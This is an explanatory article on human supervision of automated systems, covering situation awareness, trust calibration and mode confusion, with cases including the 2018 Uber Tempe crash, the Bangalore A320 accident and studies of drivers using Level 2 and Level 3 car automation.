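# Interfaces that show people what an AI system is doing, how sure it is and where its limits lie

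## What must a person who supervises an automated system know, and when is their trust calibrated?

Autopilots fly airliners for much of a flight, driver-assistance systems steer and brake cars, image classifiers mark suspicious areas on medical scans, and language models draft text and code. All of these systems sometimes make mistakes, so the organisations that use them usually keep a person in charge, the operator, who can correct or overrule the system. The operator may be a pilot, driver, clinician or software user. Operators cannot look inside the system, so they depend on its interface (the screens, lights, sounds and text that report its state) to learn what it is doing, how likely it is to be right and which conditions it cannot handle.

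Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined the supervision of automated systems long before machine learning became common. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation can make the operator's job more crucial and more difficult, and Mica Endsley argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the warning also applies to AI. Designers want an interface to make operators more aware of the situation, match their trust to the system's real ability, and improve their decisions, but it can do one of these without the others. An operator may know exactly what a system is doing and still trust it too much, or may trust it about the right amount and learn of a problem too late to act.

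### A test drive in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, was travelling at 39 mph. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system and to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records in its 2019 report.

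The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then held back all emergency braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false detections would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it expected the operator to take control in the meantime. The operator received no alert when the delay began, and an alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

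The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash, towards a phone streaming a television show, and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

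She had responded to an alert earlier in the drive. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control within three seconds. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would have left her 1.2 seconds, less than half the time she had used before, although the earlier alert was not an emergency and people can react faster in one. To step in comfortably, she had to notice the problem herself before the software recognised it.

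### What the operator has to know

Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Endsley defined it in 1988 in three levels, and the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopted her definition. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things around you, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is predicting what they will do in the near future. Each level depends on the one below it. For example, an operator who has not seen a pedestrian cannot understand that she is crossing or predict where she will be in three seconds.

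An operator must be aware of more than the road. Endsley distinguishes awareness of the task and its surroundings (taskwork awareness), of the automated system (agent awareness) and of how the person and the system share the work (teamwork awareness). Each kind has the same three levels, so the operator in Tempe needed to know nine things.

| | The task | The system | The division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
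| Level 1: perceive | A person with a bicycle is on the road ahead | The car is holding its speed, and its classification of the object keeps changing | The automated mode is on |
| Level 2: understand | She is crossing, and not at a crosswalk | The software has not recognised a pedestrian and has no plan to brake for her | In an emergency, Uber counts on the operator to act first |
| Level 3: project | She will be in the car's lane within seconds | The car will carry on at about the same speed | Unless the operator brakes now, hard braking will not happen |

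She could see what was in the first column through the windscreen. The second column was harder to know. She could have felt that the car was not slowing down, but the tablet beside her displayed the route and the vehicle's movement along it, which did not show that the software kept changing its classification of an object. Knowledge of the third column came mostly from training. What belongs in that column also changes whenever the operator or the system switches the automation on or off during a drive, so an operator who is wrong about which mode is active (mode confusion) gets it wrong even with a perfect view of the road.

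A more recent case shows that a supervisor can know exactly what they must decide and still get it wrong. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No" and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The car was stationary, the question was specific, and the decision was clearly the worker's. The mistake concerned the task itself, at level 1 or level 2. Investigators have not yet determined why the worker gave that answer, so it is too early to blame the display, the video or the person.

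### Why monitoring erodes awareness

The operator in Tempe had completed a three-week training programme, had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB analysed her glances from the car's inward-facing camera and found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that night looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, one loop earlier, without consequence. The NTSB judged her long distraction to be a typical effect of automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less because it keeps working.

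People who supervise an automated system can end up what researchers call "out of the loop". The National Academies trace this to three sources. People are bad at watching for rare events, and the more they trust a system, the less they watch it. Many automated systems also give poor feedback about what they are doing. And people are less engaged when they only watch a task than when they do it. Competing activities make all of this worse, and they are hard to eliminate through design because tasks are often automated to free people for other activities.

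Endsley summarized some thirty years of such findings as the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. "More automation" here covers more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of control and longer sequences of work. A related finding, called the lumberjack effect, is that more automation improves performance as long as everything works but causes a larger drop in performance when something fails.

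The conundrum concerns how ready the operator is when a failure occurs, not the total number of accidents. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system fails once in 100 trips and an alert operator catches nine failures in ten. In 10,000 trips there are 100 failures, and the operator misses 10. If the system becomes five times as reliable, it fails only 20 times, but if the operator relaxes and catches just one failure in five, 16 are missed, which is more than before. If the system improves until it fails once in 10,000 trips, even this inattentive operator misses fewer than one on average. The danger lies between these extremes, where the system is reliable enough that the operator relaxes but still fails often enough to need close supervision.

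The conundrum describes the direction of the curve, which is the same in laboratory studies and accident reports, but not how steep the real curve is. Accident reports are also a skewed sample. Endsley cites a study of large airlines that counted 26 accidents from 1972 to 2013 in which the crew had serious trouble understanding their automation. Such a count leaves out every flight on which the pilots noticed the problem and fixed it.

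Operators could compensate for low awareness, for example by looking around more or putting the phone away, but they mostly do not know when it is low. In an analysis that pooled 37 studies, Endsley found that people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with their measured awareness. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. The same driver can experience both, because someone who no longer has to steer can look around more and sometimes sees more than before, but at other times their attention drifts. Their awareness becomes more variable, and they cannot reliably tell which state they are in.

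The design implications are disputed. One option is to leave people with more of the work. The National Academies found that intermediate levels of automation give operators better awareness than full automation, but generally not by enough to solve the problem. Another option is to stop depending on the operator alone. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking alone would have avoided the crash in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made these functions available during automated driving, put a second operator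 back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. For this emergency, a second automatic system looks like a better safeguard than any improvement to the tablet.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The record shows only that the operator in Tempe behaved as if the car needed no watching, which does not establish that she trusted it too much. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that another agent, human or machine, will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the driving to the car or accepting a recommendation. In this account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may be too busy to set it up, and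 a clerk who distrusts a program may use it anyway because the queue is long. Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own skill, since those who think they can do the job better by hand tend to do so.

People's general attitude toward automation can be very different from how they behave when using it. In a study that Lee and See discuss, participants filled in a questionnaire on their tendency to be complacent about automation, then monitored automation of constant reliability. Those with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the failures and those with low scores detected 18.7%, although one would expect the more complacent group to detect fewer.

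Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the field's terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for the practice of automating whatever can be automated and leaving people with the rest, without regard for how well they can do it. Abuse by designers and managers encourages both misuse and disuse.

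False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. In an invented example, a hazard is present in 1 case out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of hazards but also goes off in 5% of harmless cases. It will produce about 50 false alarms for every true one. An operator who learns to ignore it is being reasonable, but will probably ignore the true alarm too. Uber faced a version of this trade-off when it chose to delay emergency braking, which reduced false reactions but made the reaction to a real hazard late.

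Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add two properties that average trust can hide. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better from worse performance. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the system's ability barely changes their trust. Specificity is whether trust varies by function and by moment or applies only to the system as a whole.

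Specificity matters most to someone who must decide whether to step in. An operator who had seen 73 uneventful runs could have fairly judged the Uber system's average performance on that route. But the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the same level of trust was far too high for the few seconds when one did. Usefully calibrated trust therefore rises and falls with what the system can do in the case at hand. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe an exact match between trust and capability as the optimal result of the process by which people adjust their trust, and note that research on that process was still scarce.

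### Why the acceptance rate can mislead

The same problem turns up when researchers count decisions. Imagine a system that is right in 80 cases out of 100. Its operator accepts 76 of the 80 right outputs and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, 90 in all. An acceptance rate of 90% for a system with 80% accuracy looks like a slight excess of reliance. Separating the right outputs from the wrong ones gives a different picture:

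- underreliance, the share of right outputs that the operator rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%
- overreliance, the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts, is 14 out of 20, or 70%

This operator lets through most of the errors they are there to catch. This is hard to see in the overall rate because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one.

The effect on decisions depends on what happens after a rejection. In the simplest case, there are two possible answers, one of them right, and rejecting the system's output means choosing the other. The operator is then right in 82 cases, made up of the 76 right outputs they accepted and the 6 wrong ones they rejected, which is two more than the system gets right alone. Other operators who also accept 90 outputs could do much better or much worse.

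| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the example | 76 | 14 | 5% | 70% | 82 |
| Operator who rejects 10 outputs at random | 72 | 18 | 10% | 90% | 74 |
| Operator who rejects only wrong outputs | 80 | 10 | 0% | 50% | 90 |

The operator who rejects at random accepts outputs at the same rate as the others but does worse than the system alone. A display therefore helps people when it widens the gap between how often they accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, not simply when it makes them accept more or fewer. In the example that gap is 25 percentage points (95% minus 70%), and for the random operator it is zero.

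### Transparency and explanation

To widen that gap, an operator needs information about the system that is relevant to the case at hand. The National Academies distinguish two kinds. Display transparency provides a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of situation awareness. Explainability provides a retrospective account of the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) makes the same distinction: awareness depends on displays of the present and near future, whereas explanations mainly help the operator build a mental model, a general picture of how the system works.

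In the Tempe crash, a transparent display might have shown the operator, three seconds before impact, that there was an object ahead, that the system kept changing its classification and that the car's planned path continued straight ahead. The explanation, which investigators worked out later, was that the system discarded the pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified her, so it could not predict her path properly. An operator who had learned this in training would have known to be wary of people crossing in the middle of a block, but she would have had no time to take it in while the car was travelling at 44 mph.

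When there is time, such as when a doctor considers a recommended treatment, an explanation can directly inform the decision. In fast work, the National Academies committee expected operators to depend on the real-time display, and explanations to improve their understanding for next time. Endsley adds a reason for live displays that is specific to machine learning. Software that changes with new data can make an operator's mental model obsolete, and a live display can show changes that earlier training couldn't cover. She says the display should show, among other things, what the system perceives and how it interprets it, its mode and goals, how well it can handle the current and coming situations, what it will do next, and how confident it is.

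The length of that list is also a problem. The National Academies report a dissenting view, which they attribute to Miller (2021), that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system while it works, and so must get the information in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. More basically, transparency helps only when the operator is looking. In Tempe, even an excellent display would have needed something to draw the operator's eyes up from her phone. Some studies in the National Academies' review also found that explanations with no meaningful new information still raised people's trust, so people may rely on a system more without judging it any better.

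### How researchers measure awareness and trust

Two common ways to measure situation awareness are the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) and the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). In SAGAT, the researcher freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the nearest vehicle is or what the system will do next, then checks the answers against the simulation's record. In SPAM, the researcher asks the questions while the task is running and the displays are still visible. The researcher scores the speed of the answers as well as their accuracy, on the assumption that someone who answers quickly already knew the answer or knew where to look.

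The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate their own understanding of the situation, the demands on their attention and the attention they had to spare. It is easy to administer and works outside a simulator. Because self-ratings match measured awareness poorly, a higher SART score is stronger evidence that people felt more aware than that they actually were more aware.

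Researchers usually measure trust as an attitude, using a questionnaire on which operators rate statements about the system, for example that it is dependable. Repeating the questionnaire during a session can show whether trust drops after a failure. An average score cannot show whether trust is calibrated. To test that, researchers have to vary how well the system performs and check whether trust changes with it.

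Behavioural measures record how often operators accept an output, check it, override it or look away. They measure reliance, which depends on workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own skill as well as on trust. To calculate rates of overreliance and underreliance, researchers must also know which outputs were correct, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but often impossible at work.

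## Why do people lose track of which mode a system is in?

A mode is a state in which a system follows a particular set of rules, so the same input can have different results in different modes. In some text editors, pressing "d" types a letter in one mode and starts a delete command in another. Someone who is wrong about the mode can delete text by accident. The psychologist Donald Norman included such mode errors in his 1981 classification of slips. He later wrote that a way to produce them is to make people do the same thing differently in different modes.

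People lose track of modes on household devices too. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a universal remote control with one button each for the television, stereo, video recorder and cable box. If someone starts a film on the video recorder and then rushes to mute the sound, the mute button does nothing, because it works only in television mode. The remote has no display and its buttons don't stay down, so users can tell which mode it is in only by remembering which device button they pressed last.

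Mistakes of this kind usually do little harm. The remote does nothing until someone presses a button, and the user soon notices that the sound is still on. Automated systems made mode errors more serious because they act for long periods without input and can change mode by themselves.

### Modes that change without a command

Sarter and Woods examined this problem in airliners in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a report to NASA. It includes the manuscript of their 1995 essay *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, which researchers still cite in work on automated cars. They studied the flight management system, a computer that can follow a planned route and altitude profile for most of a flight. Pilots either program a series of targets into it or dial in a single target, such as a new altitude, and choose a mode to reach it. There are at least five ways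 just to change altitude. Text labels on one of the main flight displays show which modes are active.

A pilot can follow all this fairly easily as long as the mode changes only on command, but it can also change in other ways:

- The aircraft reaches a target. For example, it arrives at the selected altitude and the system switches from climbing to level flight.
- A protection limit takes effect. If a pilot has chosen a climb rate so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system drops that mode and enters another, and the climb rate can change dramatically.
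- A pilot's action has a side effect. The same turn of a knob may only store a new target at one moment and change the mode at another.
- The other pilot enters an instruction, and the system carries it out without needing both pilots to agree.

Because of these changes, Sarter and Woods thought the older idea of mode error was too narrow. The user of a text editor has to do something to make a mode error, but the supervisor of an automated system can also go wrong by doing nothing, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did while their ship drifted off course. Supervisors therefore need mode awareness, which means knowing which mode is active, what the system will do in it and what they must do. Since the mode may change without their input, they also have to anticipate the next change.

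When an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the system had changed mode as a side effect of the pilot selecting a new altitude. Sarter and Woods describe the crash from a press account of the investigation. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, which put the system into a phase called altitude acquisition. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. Pilots usually start the mode called "open descent" by selecting an altitude and then pulling the knob, but during altitude acquisition, selecting a lower altitude is enough. In open descent, the engines go to idle, and the system controls speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch and ignores any altitude limits that the crew have programmed. The aircraft descended much too fast. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle, and the aircraft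 hit the ground short of the runway.

The pilot's belief about the active mode probably stopped matching the display when he selected the lower altitude. The label for the active mode changed, but he presumably thought he had only entered a new target and so had no reason to check the label. Sarter and Woods infer this belief from what he did, so it is less certain than the sequence of modes.

### What pilots knew and what they missed

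To find out how common such surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The researchers asked for ratings and descriptions of actual incidents. The replies contained 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In most of these, the system switched out of the chosen climb or descent rate to protect the airspeed. Another 38 reports concerned how the system calculates and follows a vertical path.

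In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 feet, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point on the display where its descent should have begun, it did not descend. By the time the pilots worked out why, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. Once they started the descent, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

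These counts don't measure how often surprises happen per flight. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Pilots also can't report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't discovered. Sarter and Woods therefore ran a second study in which every pilot faced the difficult situations.

Twenty airline pilots flew a 60-minute simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with this type of automated cockpit, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training for it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They did much worse on less common ones:

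- Just before takeoff, the researchers asked how the pilots would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it did so only because he believed it was standard procedure.
- Five pilots could predict both of the important mode labels that appear during the takeoff run. Twelve could name one, and three could name neither.
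- Three pilots knew all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent, and seven knew none. Another seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that does not. A pilot who has to turn away quickly from another aircraft may not have time to try several.
- None of the six trainees could say what happens when a pilot sets too steep a climb rate, and neither could five of the 14 experienced pilots. The answer is the protective mode change that so many pilots had reported in the questionnaire.

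The pilots also flew part of the final approach without a working glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. When the signal failed, its indications disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. The researchers did not time this precisely, but it suggests that removing something from a screen is a poor way to alert people to a failure.

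Many of the other results come from what pilots said they would do. A pilot who forgets to mention the automatic throttle might still feel the levers move and hold them back, and two pilots said they would do this. Sarter and Woods doubted it, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to advance has no reason to hold them. The study also covers only one aircraft type and a small group of volunteers, so its percentages should not be applied to pilots in general. Still, it shows that experienced pilots can operate a system well every day and not know what it will do in a rare situation. Some of them were surprised by this after the flight, including one who said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

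About 15% of the pilots had a different problem. They left the automatic throttle out of their answer but could correctly describe afterwards what it does during takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning that the person has learned the fact but does not think of it when they need it.

In a later report, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They found that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Most surprises have no serious consequences, and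 crews usually have enough time to respond once they notice the mismatch, though at Bangalore they had only ten seconds.

### Finding an ambiguity before anyone uses the system

Experiments with pilots require a working system or at least a simulator, but Andre and Degani showed that designers can find some confusing modes on paper. Their example is an incident that happened to Degani in a car with cruise control.

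A driver on a motorway on a rainy night set the cruise control at 40 mph. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was still on. At his exit he took his foot off the accelerator, expecting to coast down the ramp and slow for a bend into a busy intersection. Just below 40 mph the cruise control took over again, the car jolted forward, and he lost control as it sped into the intersection. Luckily, no other cars were there.

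Andre and Degani describe the driver and the car together as being at one of five levels:

1. Cruise control is off, and the driver controls the speed.
2. It is on but has no stored speed, and the driver controls the speed.
3. It is on and has a stored speed, but the driver has braked and now controls the speed.
4. It is engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the accelerator.
5. It is engaged and controls the speed.

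The driver's actions directly cause nearly every change between levels. The exception is the change from level 4 to level 5, which happens by itself when the car slows to the stored speed.

A driver might have a simpler model with two states, "I control the speed" and "the car controls the speed". In this model, pressing the brake or the accelerator gives control back to the driver until they press a cruise control button again. Running this invented model alongside the five levels shows where it fails.

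| Event | Actual level | Driver's model | Does the car do what the driver expects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches cruise control on | 2 | I control the speed | Yes |
| Driver sets the speed at 40 mph | 5 | The car controls the speed | Yes |
| Driver accelerates to 60 mph | 4 | I control the speed | Yes |
| Driver releases the accelerator | 4 | I control the speed | Yes, the car slows down |
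| Car slows to 40 mph | 5 | I control the speed | No, the car stops slowing and holds 40 mph |

The driver is surprised in the last row, but their mental model was already wrong when they accelerated. It treats levels 1 to 4 as a single state, "I control the speed". If the driver releases the accelerator at levels 1 to 3, the car keeps slowing down, but at level 4 it slows only to the stored speed of 40 mph. To predict this correctly, the model needs another state, "I control the speed until the car slows to 40 mph".

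Teaching drivers the better model would not be enough. Andre and Degani point out that the controls look the same at level 2 and level 4, so even a driver who understands the system perfectly has to remember whether they set a speed earlier to know what will happen when they release the accelerator. Andre and Degani deliberately assumed that the driver remembers nothing, because they think a display should provide this information. That assumption is strict if the driver set the speed ten seconds ago, but it becomes reasonable after ten miles.

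To write the check as a rule, let *d(s)* be what the driver can see in state *s*, and let *b(s, e)* be what the car does when event *e* happens in that state. The interface is ambiguous if two states *s* and *t* have *d(s) = d(t)* but, for some event *e*, *b(s, e)* and *b(t, e)* differ in a way that matters to the driver. For the cruise control, *s* is level 2, *t* is level 4 and *e* is slowing to 40 mph with the accelerator released. A designer can look for such pairs in a list of states before building anything.

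This analysis can find places where confusion is possible, but it can't predict how often people will be confused. It also can't guarantee that they will notice a visible difference on the display, such as the missing glideslope indications in the simulator.

### Drivers in cars with several levels of automation

Many newer cars have more modes than Degani's. Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. At Level 2, the car helps with steering and speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver can do something else, but must take over when the car sends a takeover request. The driver of a car that offers both levels therefore has to switch between two different jobs.

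Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, watched 16 people drive such a car on a public highway in Gothenburg. They used a modified Volvo with a driver hidden in the back seat, who took over whenever the participant switched on the simulated Level 3. The participants had all used adaptive cruise control before, and the researchers explained both levels to them before the drive, which lasted about 45 minutes. The observers recorded five kinds of problem:

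- Drivers tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 when it was not available.
- Three drivers switched Level 2 off by accident, six times in all, by using the brake or accelerator. They noticed after a while but did not understand the cause, and some did it again.
- Five drivers took their hands off the wheel, or held them just above it, during Level 2. This happened 11 times, although Level 2 required hands on the wheel.
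- Three drivers kept their hands on the wheel during Level 3, on 12 occasions, although they did not have to.
- Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover request. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it had returned to manual driving.

Taking your hands off the wheel at Level 2 is more dangerous than keeping them on at Level 3, because it can leave nobody ready to steer, while at Level 3 you only lose some comfort. A driver may also hold the wheel at Level 3 because they don't trust the system, even though they know which mode it is in. The study had 16 drivers and a researcher in the passenger seat, so it can show that these problems occur on real roads soon after a normal introduction, but not how common they are among owners or whether they fade with months of practice.

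In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, most of them in the United States and the United Kingdom, about what they expect when they interrupt the automation. For each event, respondents said whether the driver or the car would then be mainly responsible for steering, keeping a distance and controlling speed. The table gives the percentage who answered "the driver".

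| Event | Steering | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: driver brakes | 77% | 85% | 87% |
| Level 2: driver turns the wheel | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| Level 2: driver accelerates | 44% | 73% | 86% |
| Level 3: driver brakes | 52% | 74% | 83% |
| Level 3: driver turns the wheel | 85% | 43% | 43% |
| Level 3: driver accelerates | 41% | 67% | 82% |
| Level 3: car sends a takeover request | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |

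People mostly agree about the task that their action directly affects. They are split on whether turning the wheel also ends the car's speed control and whether accelerating also ends its steering control. On average, less than 3% chose "I don't know". Respondents also expected the car to keep doing more of the driving at Level 3. At that level, 23% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel after turning it themselves.

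The researchers then compared the Level 2 answers with the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands. In all nine, speed and distance control stay on after the driver turns the wheel, so about half of the respondents were wrong for every car. For other events, the right answer depends on the car. Braking, for example, switches off the steering function in five of the nine. A driver who correctly remembers how one car works can therefore be wrong about the next.

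The survey is a limited measure of knowledge. Many respondents had never used these functions, and only 284 had experience with lane keeping. The wording may also have affected the answers about steering, because in many cars lane keeping only assists a driver who still does most of the steering. Respondents were nearly unanimous about takeover requests, but three of 16 drivers in Gothenburg were confused by their first one. People may know that they have to take over but be unsure afterwards whether any assistance is still on.

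Some drivers don't even know which functions their car has. For *Do I have it?*, a study from Delft University of Technology, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 car owners in the United States whose models had both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard equipment. Of these, 17.1% believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% believed it lacked lane keeping. Someone who doesn't know a function exists will be puzzled if it comes on, and won't suspect it when the car behaves strangely. The study did not measure whether drivers know which mode is active. Because every car in the sample had both functions, it also could not detect the more dangerous mistake of relying on a function the car doesn't have.

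### Three failures that need different remedies

A driver may take their hands off the wheel at Level 2 for any of three reasons. They may not have noticed that the car is at Level 2, or they may know this but believe that Level 2 allows hands-free driving. Or they may know the rule and break it, out of habit after a spell at Level 3 or to test what the car can do. These cases look the same on video, but asking the driver which mode the car is in and what they have to do in that mode can help to separate them. A driver who answers both questions correctly while their hands are off the wheel knows the rule and is breaking it.

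When people have not seen the mode, the display should make it easier to notice. In the Gothenburg study, drivers took their hands off the wheel seven times with an interface that had a small hands-on-wheel icon, and four times with one that had a large picture in the centre. Kim and colleagues think the picture helped, but a difference of three incidents is weak evidence.

A clearer label does little for people who can see the mode but misunderstand its rules. Fewer modes and more predictable changes between them would help these people. Kim and colleagues propose, for instance, that a takeover request should always return the car to manual driving. The car in Gothenburg already worked this way and still surprised two drivers, so people would have to learn the rule. If every manufacturer adopted it, they would only have to learn it once. Reducing the number of modes is harder, because different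 customers want different functions and each mode may be the most efficient in some situation. Training can prevent some of the remaining confusion. Sarter and Woods wanted pilots to practise changing between modes in unusual situations, since pilots with inert knowledge know the facts but not when to use them.

More information is unlikely to help someone who understands the mode but does not act accordingly. Designers could instead use a forcing function, which stops a person from continuing until they have corrected the problem. Sarter and Woods warn that this works only if there is a single correct action or the system can infer what the operator intends. Otherwise it will interrupt people who are doing the right thing, possibly at the worst moment. A forcing function would suit a rule such as "keep your hands on the wheel at Level 2", because the rule does not depend on the driver's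 plans and the car can check it with a sensor. It would suit the altitude selection at Bangalore much less well, since a pilot may have good reasons to choose a lower altitude and the system cannot easily tell whether they also want the engines at idle.

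## How can a display make the current mode and a change of mode noticeable?

A mode display should make clear which mode is active and what the operator has to do in it, and it should draw the operator's attention to a change of mode when they are looking elsewhere. A display can do the first well and still do the second badly. Airliners are the best example of this, because they have shown their modes as short text labels for decades.

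### What a flight mode annunciator shows

The labels appear on the flight mode annunciator, a strip usually at the top of the primary flight display, which shows the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, includes a generic version that NASA used for research. It has separate labels for roll, which turns the aircraft, and pitch, which makes it climb or descend. Most real annunciators also show the mode of the automatic throttle. Each axis has two lines of text. The engaged mode, which is controlling the aircraft now, is green. The armed mode, in white, will take over by itself once some condition is met, such as reaching the radio beam that leads to the runway.

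An aircraft approaching an airport might show these four labels:

| | Roll | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged (green) | HDG (hold the selected heading) | ALT (hold the altitude) |
| Armed (white) | LAPPR (follow the beam sideways) | VAPPR (follow the beam down) |

A pilot who knows the abbreviations can tell from this that the aircraft is flying level on a fixed heading, and that it will turn and descend by itself when it meets the beam. The labels are compact, but the pilot has to remember most of what they mean. In 2004, Boeing researchers counted about 25 thrust, roll and pitch modes in a typical airliner. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant, described in Aviation Today a study that found 289 rules for changes between the vertical modes alone of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of these rules. Many of the labels also looked alike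 but stood for very different flight paths.

### Why pilots miss a label that changes in front of them

Many displays draw a box around a new label for a few seconds. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing's research found that pilots still missed 30–40% of the changes that their display marked with a green box. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

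Neither figure measures how often pilots make dangerous errors in everyday flying, because the experimenters chose changes that would matter if the pilot missed them. In everyday flying, a pilot who overlooks the box after just pressing a button has usually missed nothing important. But the experiment shows that a correct and visible label isn't enough when pilots have no reason to check it.

Pilots can miss a change in a mode label partly because people see sharply only in a small area, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. A pilot has to look almost straight at a label to read it. Outside that area, people notice movement and flicker much better than they can read letters, but replacing one short word with another makes only a tiny, brief flicker. A pilot who looks a minute later can't tell from the label that it has changed.

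A box gives the pilot more time to notice the change. Suppose a pilot looks at the annunciator at random times, on average once every 20 seconds, and the box doesn't attract their attention. The chance that they look at least once during a 10-second box is 1 − e^(−10/20), or about 39%. A 30-second box would raise this to about 78%, but several boxes would often be on the screen at once during busy phases of flight. A flashing box may attract the pilot's attention sooner, so flashing can matter more than duration.

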